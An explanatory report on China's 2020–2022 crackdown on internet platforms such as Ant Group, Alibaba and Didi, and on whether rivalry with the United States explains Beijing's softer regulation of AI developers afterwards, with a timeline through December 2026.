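# China's 2020–2022 platform crackdown and its treatment of AI developers: does rivalry with the United States loosen regulation?

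## What are the platform crackdown, China's AI rules and the race framing?

The platform crackdown was a series of investigations, fines, bans and new laws that the Chinese government aimed at the country's consumer internet companies from November 2020 to 2022. It began when regulators halted a share offering by Ant Group, a payments and lending company, and spread to Alibaba, the ride-hailing company Didi and many others. China began issuing AI rules in the same years. They cover recommendation algorithms (the software that picks what a user sees next), synthetic images and video, and, since 2023, chatbots and other generative AI. Race framing means treating AI policy as a contest with a rival country, so that people judge a rule by whether it weakens their own country's position.

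The puzzle is why China's party-state acted harshly in one period and mildly in the next, often toward the same companies. Alibaba is the clearest example, since it runs online marketplaces and also trains Qwen, a family of AI models. In April 2021 the competition authority fined it $2.8 billion. In April 2023 regulators published a strict draft regulation on generative AI, and by July, after hearing objections from scholars and companies, they had a softer version ready. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, date a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022 and a "Catch-Up Era" from then until early 2025.

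Rivalry with the United States is only one possible explanation for China's easier treatment of AI developers. These are the companies that train and release AI models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the AI divisions of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese leaders had described AI as a field of international competition since 2017, but much else changed around the end of 2022. Economic growth for the year fell to 3.1 percent, and protests broke out against the pandemic lockdowns. AI developers are also still regulated. Enforcement intensified in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

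### Who makes the rules

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that many bodies shape Chinese regulation, though outsiders often picture orders running straight from Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Communist Party, to company executives. The party leadership (Xi, the Politburo and the larger Central Committee) sets priorities and can overrule anyone. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issues national plans and ranks above the ministries, while the National People's Congress, the legislature, passes formal laws. The first binding AI regulations came from ministries and agencies, which compete with one another for influence. Neither the State Council nor the Congress took part.

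The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, is the most important agency here. It pushed its concerns about algorithms onto the Central Committee's agenda, wrote the draft rules, and then recruited other bodies to co-sign the final texts, which gave them a stake in enforcement. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the competition authority that fined Alibaba, co-signed the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms but not the 2022 rules on synthetic media. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which led AI policy in the years after 2017 when policy focused on promoting the technology, signed neither.

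The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, became involved in AI regulation late but rose quickly. It is listed second on the July 2023 regulation, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan consider this significant because Chinese officials judge a ministry's influence partly by signature order. The NDRC, whose job is to promote growth, now had a say in rules that the CAC, the content regulator, had led.

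Xi's personal involvement in regulation varies. Sheehan attributes to Xi the decision to cancel Ant's share offering and comments on the plan to curb private tutoring, but in mid-2023 saw no sign that Xi was paying the same attention to AI rules. State media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, and the rules were not as uncompromising as the policies he takes up himself.

### How a rule comes about

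A regulation often starts from a party signal. At Politburo study sessions, an expert lectures and Xi speaks, and the state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary. The sessions also show lower officials what the leadership cares about, according to the editors' note to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of Xinhua's summary of the October 2018 session on AI.

Party documents serve the same purpose, and the rules on recommendation algorithms show the whole process. In 2017 party officials became alarmed by ByteDance's news apps, because algorithms decided what appeared in each reader's feed and the party was losing control of the public agenda. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on such algorithms in a five-year outline on law and society. The CAC published a draft for comment in August 2021 and issued the final text, with three co-signatories,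 on the last day of that year. The rules took effect in March 2022. While they were being developed, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argued over what they should contain. Sheehan considers this debate unusually open by Chinese standards, though nobody in it will press for a solution that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. Companies sometimes get what they want. Tencent popularised the phrase "deep synthesis" as a substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators used it in the title of the 2022 rules.

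Most of these texts rank below a law. Agencies issue them as "provisions" or "measures", and "interim" in a title means that the agencies expect to revise the text. The most important example here is the Interim Measures of July 2023, China's regulation on generative AI services offered to the public. Sheehan calls the general method iterative. When a rule proves flawed or too narrow, regulators write another to address the problem, and they accept that this will cause some confusion among companies. Much of the practical detail then appears in technical standards. After the Interim Measures came out, TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, drafted security requirements that showed developers more exactly how to comply. It is therefore hard to judge a Chinese regulation's practical effect from its wording until the standard exists and officials have begun to enforce the regulation.

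Chinese regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote a book on China's regulation of big technology companies, explained why to Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*. Regulators answer to the leadership, so they do very little while it favours an industry or its wishes are unclear. Once the signal changes, every agency wants to prove its loyalty and does too much. Bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up the hierarchy, so the leadership learns about the damage late and then reverses course abruptly. Zhang sees the platform crackdown, which by this account lasted about eighteen months and eased in early 2022, as one full cycle of this pattern. If she is right, regulation can ease after a harsh period without a foreign rival causing it.

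The CAC still regulates through campaigns, but with narrower targets. By September 2026, a nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI tools had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Local regulators chose their own methods. Those in the city of Beijing had platforms upgrade their content review, and those in Shanghai pressed for internal audits. The penalties the CAC publicised were against offending accounts, websites and apps, while the companies behind the large chatbots, including Alibaba and ByteDance, tightened their own checks.

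### What "race" can mean

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines race framing as an argument against regulation. The argument is that because outrunning the adversary decides everything, a state should minimize any rule that might slow its developers. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this conclusion and sees the argument at work in both the United States and China. "Race" can mean several things, though, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

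Leaders may sincerely believe that their country is in a contest. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". In an April 2025 speech, summarised in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he spoke of winning superiority in AI and mastering high-end chips. He also warned of unprecedented risks and asked for faster work on laws and early-warning systems. Xi uses such speeches to instruct officials as well as to state beliefs, so they are weak evidence of what he privately thinks.

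It also matters which contest China's leaders have in mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance circulates almost only in the West and does not match China's own framing. The Chinese texts partly support this. They refer to competition throughout, but over industry, chips and scientific standing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ initiative, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). That article's author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent. China's position could also change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes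 a warning that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

Companies can use the US-China rivalry to argue against regulation whether or not they believe in it. Transformer collects American examples, including the 2024 campaign against a Californian AI safety bill, but grants that some of the people making the argument have legitimate concerns. In China, a similar argument is made without mentioning a rival. The scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in party circles, and Singer and Sheehan think it captures the mood in which officials softened the generative AI rules.

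A race can also be a planning goal, as in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. The plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called AI "a new focus of international competition" but said that China still trailed the developed countries in basic theory and high-end chips. China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

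Each date also came with a target for regulation: ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a body of AI law and a capacity for security assessment by 2025, and more comprehensive laws by 2030. The drafters planned for leadership and regulation together. The 2030 goal stayed the same from 2017 onward, through both episodes, so it cannot by itself explain why the government was harsh in 2021 and mild in 2023. If rivalry made the difference, something about the rivalry must have changed, such as how far behind Chinese leaders believed their country was.

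### Regulatory limits and mutual restraint

Regulatory limits are binding restrictions that a government places on its own companies, such as the Interim Measures, which China adopted without asking anything of the United States. Mutual restraint means that two rival states each limit their own AI development or use on the understanding that the other does the same. A government that regulates its companies strictly may still refuse any agreement with a rival, and rivals may agree on limits for their armed forces without affecting companies.

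Something close to that last case happened in November 2026. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

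Talks alone do not amount to mutual restraint. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described its purpose as sharing testing methods and alerting each other to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and neither government gives up any capability by doing that.

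### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

Most of the dates up to 2025 follow Sheehan and Singer and Sheehan; those for autumn 2026 follow Xinhua and AsiaOne.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan. |
| October 2018 | The Politburo holds its first study session on AI. |
| November 2020 | Regulators halt Ant Group's share offering. |
| December 2020 | SAMR announces an antitrust investigation of Alibaba. |
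| April 2021 | SAMR fines Alibaba $2.8 billion. |
| July 2021 | The CAC opens a cybersecurity investigation of Didi, just after its US listing. |
| December 2021 | The CAC and three other bodies issue rules on recommendation algorithms. |
| Early 2022 | The government signals an easing of the platform crackdown. |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. |
| 25 November 2022 | The CAC and two ministries issue rules on deep synthesis. |
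| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| April 2023 | The CAC publishes draft rules on generative AI. |
| July 2023 | The CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies issue the Interim Measures. |
| October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative. |
| May 2024 | Chinese and American officials hold talks on AI in Geneva. |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model. |
| March 2025 | Regulators adopt labelling rules for AI-generated content, effective that September. |
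| April 2025 | The Politburo holds its second study session on AI. |
| March 2026 | China releases its 15th Five-Year Plan. |
| April 2026 | China issues the companion rules, on AI services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. |
| September 2026 | China and the United States agree to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. |
| November 2026 | The US Commerce Department further restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. |
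| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in military AI decisions. |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. |

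## What did Beijing do to Alibaba, Didi and other platforms?

Several agencies carried out the platform crackdown under different laws. The central bank led the case against Ant Group, SAMR fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan under competition law, and the CAC punished Didi over its handling of data. Other parts of the party and government closed down most for-profit tutoring and restricted children's gaming. On 11 December 2020, more than a month after the authorities had stopped Ant's listing, the Politburo called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". Officials repeated this slogan when they announced Ant's restructuring and reported on their antitrust work.

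### Ant Group

Ant grew out of Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, and by 2020 it also sold loans, insurance and investments to Alipay's users. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $35 billion, more than any previous share listing. Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October, the day after Ant settled the share price. In Interconnected's full translation of the speech, Ma likened the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a club for the elderly. He said that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they relied on collateral, and that regulators were good at forbidding things but poor at watching how they developed.

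On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting, and the next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing (Fortune, 2020). Officials had warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks. The exchange did not accuse Ant of an offence. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), it cited one article each from the national rules on new listings and its own rules, and said Ant might no longer qualify because regulators had summoned its leaders and were changing the rules on financial technology. On 5 November Ant and its underwriters halted the offering and promised refunds, which the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) described as the company's own decision.

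The central bank had been trying to rein in Ant long before Ma's speech, which many observers treat as the trigger for the whole crackdown. Angela Zhang told The Wire China that the bank had tightened its oversight of financial technology companies from 2018 and drafted further rules in the summer of 2020. It worried that Ant could borrow from state-owned banks, lend the money to consumers and carry little of the risk. Two other private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had recently ended in scandal, and the central bank would have had to step in if Ant failed too. With an expected valuation of $320 billion, Ant was bigger than J.P. Morgan. The speech may explain why the authorities acted in the week of the listing.

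Ant's restructuring took more than two years. In December 2020 the central bank told the company to concentrate on payments again, according to China Daily. In April 2021 it announced a plan in five parts, which Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) translates and annotates:

- Ant had to stop steering people who paid with Alipay towards its own credit products, a virtual credit card called Huabei and a small-loan service called Jiebei.
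- It needed a licence for its business of rating people's creditworthiness, and could collect only the personal data that this required.
- The whole group had to become a financial holding company, with capital rules similar to a bank's.
- It had to improve its governance, cut its high leverage and correct rule-breaking in its lending, insurance and wealth management.
- It had to shrink Yu'ebao, a money-market fund inside Alipay that had once been the largest in the world.

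Ma had held more than half of the voting rights, and in January 2023 Ant announced that he would give up control. The central bank closed the case on 7 July 2023 with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023). The fine was for violations involving corporate governance, consumer protection and business that only banks and insurers may do. Reuters' sources had put it at about 5 billion yuan in April and later at no less than 8 billion. The final sum included confiscated illegal income (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares, partly to supply a staff incentive plan, at a price that valued the group at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020 (Fortune, 2023).

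### Alibaba and the exclusivity rule

SAMR opened its investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) on 10 April 2021 for a practice that Chinese merchants call "choose one of two". Since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden many sellers on its marketplaces to open shops on rival platforms or join those platforms' sales promotions, sometimes in written agreements and sometimes only orally.

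Xie's *A First Look at the RMB 18.2 Billion Anti-Monopoly Penalty Decision* describes how Alibaba enforced exclusivity. Alibaba sent more visitors to the shops of sellers who complied. Its staff and software checked whether other sellers were trading elsewhere, and those they caught could lose their place in promotions or drop down the search results. In June 2019, well before the crackdown, the home appliance maker Galanz publicly accused Alibaba's Tmall marketplace of removing its products from search results after it refused to leave the rival platform Pinduoduo, according to TechNode (2021). That October, Alibaba's head of public relations called forced exclusivity a "non-issue". In November, SAMR reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies that the practice was illegal, then took no major action for a year.

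The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a dominant company from making its trading partners deal only with it, unless it has a justifiable reason. So SAMR had to define a market and show that Alibaba dominated it. Alibaba wanted the market to cover only sales by businesses to consumers. SAMR rejected this at length, as Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* shows from the text of the decision. SAMR argued that an online marketplace gives companies and individual sellers the same services, so both belong to one market. SAMR also excluded physical shops, which gave Alibaba a larger share than it would have had in a market for all retail.

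The law allows regulators to treat a company as dominant once it holds half of a market, and Alibaba was well above that. In 2019 it took 71.17 percent of the service revenue of China's ten main online marketplaces, and 61.83 percent of all goods sold online in China passed through its platforms. Both shares had fallen since 2015, when they were 86.07 and 76.21 percent, even though Alibaba was enforcing exclusivity. Because it was already losing market share to competitors before SAMR fined it, the fine did not necessarily cause any losses that followed.

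SAMR fined Alibaba 4 percent of its 455.712 billion yuan in sales within China in 2019, the last full year before the investigation. The fine was three times China's previous antitrust record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid in 2015, according to Caixin (2021). Pekingnology doubted that it would hurt the company much.

Alibaba received SAMR's objections on 6 April, waived its right to comment or ask for a hearing, and had the decision four days later, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. No hearing therefore tested SAMR's evidence. SAMR also issued sixteen instructions along with the fine. Alibaba had to report on its compliance every year for three years, announce promptly when it demoted or punished a seller, and make its services work with those of other platforms. The requirement to work with other platforms was aimed at a long feud with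 Tencent, in which each company kept the other's services off its own platforms.

SAMR used the case to put pressure on other internet companies. On 13 April, SAMR, the CAC and the tax authority called in 34 large ones, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan. The companies had one month to correct their own practices and had to promise publicly to obey the law, according to Slaughter and May.

### Didi

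Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although Chinese regulators had reportedly warned it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company and stopped it from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. The share price fell sharply, and before the end of the year Didi announced that it would leave the New York exchange. On 21 July 2022, after Didi had delisted, the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. New users could register again in January 2023.

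The CAC explained its findings in unusually detailed answers to journalists, translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. It counted 16 violations, going back to June 2015, and 64.7 billion pieces of illegally handled personal information. Most of that total came from Didi analysing passengers' travel intentions 53.976 billion times without clearly telling them. Some of the more serious findings involved smaller numbers. Didi had collected 107 million pieces of facial recognition data and nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, and had stored the national identity numbers of 57.8 million drivers unencrypted.

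These findings concern privacy, but the CAC had opened the review on national security grounds. On national security, it said only that Didi had handled data in ways that seriously affected it, pretended to comply with orders and evaded supervision. The CAC kept the details secret, so outsiders can judge whether the fine was proportionate to the privacy violations but not the charge that started the case.

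The CAC began its review of Didi under the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. When it set the fine, it also relied on the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in September and November 2021, when the review was well under way. The CAC considered them applicable because, in its view, Didi's violations had continued to the day of the decision. Adding these laws probably had a large effect on the size of the fine. It came to more than 4 percent of Didi's annual revenue, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 5 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). It was the largest data-protection fine any country had imposed until then, exceeding Amazon's $877 million fine in the European Union, according to Mayer Brown's *The CAC is Coming* (2022).

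CAC officials said that the Didi penalty was "different from regular administrative punishment" and that they wanted each such case to serve as a warning to others. The penalty is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary company could expect for the same offences.

### Meituan, tutoring, games and the data laws

In October 2021, SAMR fined Meituan, which runs China's biggest food delivery service, 3.44 billion yuan, or 3 percent of its domestic sales in the previous year. This was SAMR's second large antitrust fine, and it was for the same offence as Alibaba's. Meituan had charged restaurants a lower commission if they stayed off competing platforms. KrASIA's *China's new antitrust rules rein in sprawling marketplace platforms* describes how restaurants found this hard to refuse once the pandemic had made them dependent on deliveries. SAMR also blocked a merger between video game streaming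 companies and ended exclusive rights in online music.

For-profit tutoring received much harsher treatment. In July 2021 the party leadership and the State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit. They also barred these companies from raising money on the stock market and from teaching at weekends or during school holidays. At the end of August the authority that licenses video games limited players under 18 to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The Wire China groups online tutoring and mobile gaming as whole industries that the state banned or froze. But gaming companies kept their adult customers, while tutoring companies lost the right to profit from their main business, which no fine had done.

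The two data laws and the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms were the most lasting products of the period. The Data Security Law regulates data mainly by its importance to the state and the public, and the Personal Information Protection Law governs what companies may do with information about individuals. Both laws remained in force after the crackdown ended, and they apply to companies of every size, including those that had done nothing to prompt them.

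### What it cost

Estimates of the crackdown's total cost are weak. In a question to Zhang in *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview published by The Strategist in 2024, Project Syndicate said companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value, but did not explain how the figure was calculated. Any such figure depends on which companies it includes and which two dates it compares. Share prices also fell for other reasons in those years, such as rising American interest rates and the lockdowns of 2022. Ant's valuation fell partly because the company became a lender that has to hold capital like a bank, which makes it worth less than a technology company growing without that requirement.

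Nobody has a good count of the jobs lost either. The best-known number comes from a single tutoring company, New Oriental, whose founder, Yu Minhong, wrote in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000 people.

The effect on investment is better documented. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues studied 168 technology-related industries between 2020 and 2022 to find out whether new companies move in when a government limits what the big platforms can do. They focused on the antitrust guidelines for platforms that the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Committee issued on 7 February 2021, which covered exclusive dealing, discriminatory pricing and aggressive acquisitions. They compared the 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD, Meituan or Didi had been heavily involved before that date with the other 127.

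Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much each group changed after the guidelines and subtracts one change from the other. The result is the effect of the policy if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37 percent. Most of the decline in investment was in early funding, which founders need to try out an idea. The new companies were also less likely to resemble the big platforms.

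This is the best evidence available, but it can't isolate the effect of the antitrust guidelines. The Didi case, the tutoring ban and the data laws all came after February 2021 and hit many of the same industries, so the estimate is better read as the effect of the whole crackdown. It might be too low, because investors had already had three months to grow nervous after the Ant decision. It might also be too high as a measure of harm to the economy. Zhang says in The Strategist that the crackdown pushed both private and state investors towards "hard tech", such as advanced manufacturing and chips. If some of the money that left platform businesses went into industries in the comparison group, it would widen the gap between the exposed industries and that group without reducing China's total investment. Rong and colleagues say that investors became more cautious about the exposed industries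 and did not simply move their capital abroad, but that doesn't show how much they moved within China.

### Did it curb real abuses?

In *High Wire* (2024), her book on the crackdown, and in interviews about it, Zhang finds "few, if any, positive outcomes". Alibaba and Didi lost a little market share, but competition hardly changed, and the crackdown seems to have strengthened the incumbents. This is partly because the data laws impose compliance costs that a giant can absorb more easily than a small competitor, and partly because frightened investors stopped funding potential challengers. Zhang thinks the antitrust authorities should have acted much earlier. For over a decade they let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies almost unchecked, partly because officials avoided ruling on the offshore structures through which these companies raised foreign capital. By 2020 the two had so much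 market power that fines could do little to reduce it.

The state also gained influence through "golden shares", small stakes that government funds bought in subsidiaries of some platforms, chiefly those that run short-video apps. A golden share comes with a board seat, a say over content and a possible veto over mergers or share offerings. Golden shares predate the crackdown, and Zhang warns against overstating how much control they give officials in practice.

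Zhang told The Wire China that the regulators nonetheless had strong and legitimate reasons to go after the companies in each case. *High Wire* (Yan, 2025), a review of her book, lists the problems that had built up during the lax years: unfair competition, widespread data breaches, and delivery workers who caused traffic accidents while rushing to meet harsh deadlines.

The best evidence that enforcement changed something is that exclusivity seems to have weakened. Jiemian News' *E-commerce companies lure popular sellers after antitrust crackdown* reported that sellers were running promotions on more than one platform for Singles Day, China's largest online sale, in the autumn after Alibaba's fine. Account managers who used to be surly and hard to reach were now courting them for the best selection and the lowest prices. The article relies on sellers' accounts, and a news report cannot show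 how common the change was, but it describes what one would expect if the threat of demotion had gone. It also shows that Alibaba wasn't the only offender. One electronics seller said that Pinduoduo had told him to close a Tmall shop that brought in 10 million yuan a year.

SAMR claims other successes in the National Anti-Monopoly Bureau's *Annual Report on China's Antitrust Enforcement* (2021), including the end of unpopular exclusive music rights. The actions are real, but an agency's report on its own work is weak evidence that consumers benefited. SAMR also gained staff and the additional title of National Anti-Monopoly Bureau during the period. In a second review of *High Wire*, Yeo argues that the upgraded agency and the revised Anti-Monopoly Law support the view that Xi's government has taken an institutional and legal approach. If that is right, part of the crackdown was an overdue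 effort to build a working competition authority.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Rong and colleagues counted investments and new companies, not the commissions merchants paid or whether a shop on Tmall could also sell through Pinduoduo. A ban on exclusivity can help existing sellers and rivals even in a year when investors are afraid to fund new platforms. So the crackdown probably stopped some practices that hurt merchants, and it forced Ant to hold more capital against its risks. But it did not open the market to newcomers, which is the usual reason for limiting a dominant company. The campaign's abruptness was a major reason, because investors could not tell which business model would be the next to break a rule.

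### How it ended

The clearest early signal that the crackdown would end came on 16 March 2022, after a steep fall in Chinese share prices, when a State Council committee under Vice-Premier Liu He told regulators to finish their work on the large platforms as soon as possible. In late April the Politburo repeated that call and urged a return to "normalised" supervision. Officials never announced the end of the crackdown on a single day.

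The open cases took longer to resolve. The CAC fined Didi three months after the Politburo's April meeting, and regulators did not fine Ant until July 2023. On the day of Ant's fine, the central bank also penalised Tencent's payment company, Tenpay, by 2.4 billion yuan according to Insurance Journal and 2.99 billion according to Fortune. The securities regulator then said that most of the outstanding problems in the platforms' financial business had been corrected and that it would shift its focus to normalised supervision. Its statement covered only finance, but investors took it as good news for the whole sector, and Alibaba's shares rose in New York. By then the government wanted to restore private companies' confidence because the economy was recovering slowly from the pandemic.

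## Was rivalry with the United States absent from the crackdown?

In 2020 and 2021, Chinese leaders were confident about growth and some technologies but already alarmed about others, especially chips. Comparisons of the platform crackdown with the treatment of AI developers are often based on the premise that Beijing felt no competitive pressure in those years, which is about half true. On that view, the lack of pressure left leaders free to be harsh with their own companies, and they became gentler with AI developers because they had only just begun to feel the rivalry.

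### Growth and technological confidence

Singer and Sheehan argue for the premise. They say party leaders favour growth when they think China is technologically weak and control when they think it is strong, as they did during the platform crackdown. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, China published more AI research than any other country, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed their own AI chips. Many in the party concluded that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even overtaken it, and that strict rules would not slow China much. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and technology companies' high valuations suggested that the economy could absorb a shock.

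The 2021 growth figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Growth had been only 2.3 percent in 2020, the year of the first lockdown, and the average over the two years is about 5.3 percent. Also, no one knew the 2021 figure when the crackdown began. In December 2020, a month after regulators halted Ant's listing, the leadership held its annual Central Economic Work Conference to set priorities for the coming year. The official summary warned that the foundation of the recovery was "not yet solid".

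Leaders did see an opportunity, though. The same summary mentioned a "valuable time window" for reform, according to Caixin Global (2020). In April 2021, the Politburo again identified a window while growth was good. In *2021 letter*, the technology analyst Dan Wang interprets this as the signal to escalate. Growth therefore helps explain why the crackdown widened in the summer of 2021, but not why it started.

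The leaders' confidence in AI also had limits. Singer and Sheehan infer that confidence largely from the success of companies like SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2019. Xi sounded less sure in *Xi Jinping’s Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (Xi, 2022), a translation of remarks from October 2021, in which he called China's digital economy "big but not strong" compared with those of the major powers. Leaders were probably confident about applications such as facial recognition but anxious about the chips and basic software those applications depend on.

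### Competition in the official texts

The crackdown's slogans were about domestic problems. "Disorderly expansion of capital" was a complaint about Chinese investors and companies. "Common prosperity", which Xi made a priority in 2021, meant redistributing income from billionaires to people on low and middle incomes, as Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Pivot to the State* explains.

Angela Zhang's account of Ant in The Wire China doesn't depend on rivalry with another country either. Ant dropped "Financial" from its name in July 2020 and presented itself to investors as a technology company. This raised its valuation and, Zhang says, was meant to avoid scrutiny as a financial holding company. A central bank responsible for financial stability would have objected to that in any country.

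Beijing also ignored an argument that American executives had expected it to accept. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded to worries about the size of American technology companies by saying that China would not break up its own. Brookings' *The Chinese government embraces tech industry competition* says this argument "ran out of gas" once regulators moved against Ant and Alibaba. If Chinese leaders had judged every rule by whether it would weaken China's ability to compete with the United States, they would have hesitated to attack their most successful internet companies.

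Yet competition appears in the policy documents of the time, often beside the orders to regulate. The December 2020 Central Economic Work Conference set eight priorities. Strengthening the state's scientific and technological capacity came first, control over supply chains second, and curbing monopolies and the disorderly expansion of capital sixth. Pekingnology's *Comprehensive review of the Central Economic Work Conference readout* checked the summaries back to 2012 and found that science and technology had never before been a separate priority.

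American economic pressure was fairly plainly the reason. The trade war had begun in 2018. In the last year of the first Trump administration, the United States also campaigned against China's chip industry, including the manufacturer SMIC and Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, according to The Wire China. When the conference ended, Washington had just added SMIC and dozens of other companies to the blacklist. Asia Society likewise links Xi's growing concern about "chokehold technologies", which a foreign government could withhold, to American tariffs, sanctions and export controls.

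In the conference's sixth priority, the leaders promised to help platforms become more internationally competitive and, a few lines later, to oppose monopoly firmly. Xi repeated both promises at a meeting of the party's top economic committee on 15 March 2021, less than a month before SAMR fined Alibaba. According to the Chinese summary in PLA Daily's *推动平台经济规范健康持续发展* (2021), officials were to approach platforms from the "strategic height" of building new national competitive advantages. In the same sentence, they were told to tighten supervision, oppose monopoly and prevent the disorderly expansion of capital. Platforms were also to spend more on research and help develop core technologies.

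Such wording is partly formulaic, and the summary names no rival country. Officials also used the wording to calm investors. In Xinhua's *Xi Prescribes Solutions for Healthy Development of China's Platform Economy* (2021), Fang Aiqing, a member of the state's political advisory body, took it to mean that support for the sector would not weaken. Still, the wording shows that the leadership saw no conflict between competing and regulating. Xi presented orderly, well-supervised platforms as part of what would make China competitive, whereas race framing uses competition as an argument against regulation.

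### Didi's New York listing

The rivalry may have made Didi's punishment harsher. Financial ties between the two countries were already strained when the company listed in New York. USCC's *January 2021 Trade Bulletin* (2021), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reported that American investment restrictions were narrowing Chinese companies' access to American capital. Under a US law of December 2020, foreign companies could also lose their American listings if American inspectors were unable to examine their auditors' work.

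Many observers concluded that Beijing feared Didi's data would reach American authorities. The CAC has never published evidence that Didi handed over such data or was about to. But eight days after opening its review of Didi, it proposed requiring any company with personal data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad. Under the final version, in force since February 2022, reviewers must consider whether a foreign government could influence, control or misuse the data after the listing. The rules show that Beijing was worried about this risk, but they don't prove that the worry decided the Didi case.

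A simpler explanation is that Didi had defied its regulators. Zhang connects the case with golden shares, since a government representative on Didi's board might have vetoed the listing. This explanation concerns Beijing's authority over companies and would apply to a listing on any foreign exchange. The CAC dated Didi's violations back to 2015 but opened its review only after the listing, so the listing was almost certainly the trigger. Outsiders can't determine whether the disobedience or the American destination mattered more.

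### The "hard technology" reading

In 2021 several analysts suggested that Beijing was restricting consumer apps, such as shopping, games and social media, to push money and engineers into "hard technology", meaning chips, robotics, new materials and other fields that depend on science and manufacturing. If so, rivalry with the United States was a cause of the crackdown.

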